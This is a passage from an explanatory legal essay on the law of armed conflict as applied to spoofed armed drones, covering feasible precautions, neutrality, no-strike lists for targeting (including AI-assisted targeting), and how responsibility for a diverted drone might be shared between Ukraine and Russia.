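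"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law doesn't require an army to fit every cheap drone with the best navigation available. But if a unit has some drones that match the ground to a map and others that rely on dead reckoning, it has a strong reason to use the map-matching drones near a hospital. Some precautions take little effort, such as attacking at night when a nearby school is empty, or approaching along a line on which an overshoot would land in fields.

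An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the link is down, the operator can't see that anything is wrong, and a spoofed drone's software may not detect it either. Lawyers can disagree about whether this duty requires the designer to build in an automatic abort. The duty to take feasible precautions before launch also supports building one in, because launch may be the last chance to take them.

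An attacker may accept some civilian harm near a military target if it isn't excessive, but the law of neutrality contains no similar allowance for flying armed drones across the territory of a country outside the war. The fact that fewer than one drone in 50 strays into Estonia may help show that Ukraine has been careful, but it doesn't give Ukraine a right to cross the border.

### No-strike lists

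Armed forces also keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Planners check each proposed target against the list before they approve a strike. Jamming doesn't affect this check, because the coordinates of both the target and the listed places come from maps and surveys. Ukraine's decree on Red Square similarly removed the square from Ukraine's plans.

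The check can't protect a hospital that is missing from the list or listed with the wrong coordinates. It also can't stop a weapon that misses an approved target and hits a listed site beside it. These errors matter most where protected and military sites are close together. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and the article doesn't attribute the strike to a navigation error.

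The US military revised its targeting rules in April 2026 but did not release them, and the latest public version dates from 2018. According to NDTV, the new edition envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official said that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. If a weapon chose its own target in flight, no planner could check that target against the no-strike list beforehand. The weapon would have to carry the list as a set of no-strike zones, each with a margin for position error.

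If protected sites are scattered at random, the share of the ground that the zones cover is

1 − exp(−n × π × (r + m)²)

where n is the number of sites per square kilometre, r the radius of each site and m the margin, both in kilometres. Take a city with one site per square kilometre, each with a radius of 100 metres. With a margin of 20 metres, the zones cover about 4% of the city. With 500 metres, they cover 68%, and with 2 kilometres practically all of it. An autonomous weapon with a poor position estimate would then have almost nowhere it could attack. Its owner would be tempted to shrink the margins, which would allow more attacks but would no longer reliably protect the hospitals.

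### Who answers for a diverted drone

When a Ukrainian drone hits a building in Latvia after Russian spoofing, a case can be made against both Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine blames Russia for such border crossings, while Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace on purpose. These are political statements, but they correspond to different legal arguments.

The case against the launching state is that it sent an armed drone near the border knowing that the drone's navigation might fail. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out general rules on when a state is responsible for harm to another. They let a state plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The commission's commentary gives the example of state aircraft forced into foreign airspace by damage, loss of control or a storm. A spoofed drone resembles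 that example, but the defence isn't available to a state that helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. After dozens of crossings in a year, Ukraine could hardly call another one unforeseen. It could still argue that the interference was irresistible and that it had planned the route with a sensible margin.

Ukraine's right to defend itself against Russia doesn't settle the matter either, because Latvia has not attacked it.

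The case against a state that spoofs navigation signals depends heavily on its intent. Armies may deceive one another, and interfering with a weapon's navigation is in principle a lawful way to stop it. If Russia broadcasts false positions to protect a port and a drone strays into Estonia, the closest comparison is a drone that crashes across the border after air defences hit it. Russia's responsibility would depend on whether it took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to its neighbour. If Russian operators deliberately guided a drone into a Latvian oil depot, they would be using it as their own weapon, and the main responsibility would shift to Russia.

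More than one state can be responsible for the same crash. Ukraine might be responsible for planning a route too close to the border and Russia for diverting the drone across it, and Latvia could make a claim against each for its share. Each state's share would probably depend on how much it could have prevented.

The law is more demanding about punishing individuals. A prosecutor generally has to show that a commander meant to hit civilians or knowingly accepted a serious risk of doing so. An honest belief in a false position is usually a defence, unless the commander had good reason to distrust it. In the example of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack by the swarm.

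All these claims depend on evidence of what happened in flight. To prove a deliberate diversion, a court would need the drone's log, if it survived, and recordings of the false signals that reached the drone. To judge Ukraine's precautions, the court would need the planned route and any boundary stored on the drone. Neither Latvia nor Ukraine has made such evidence public.
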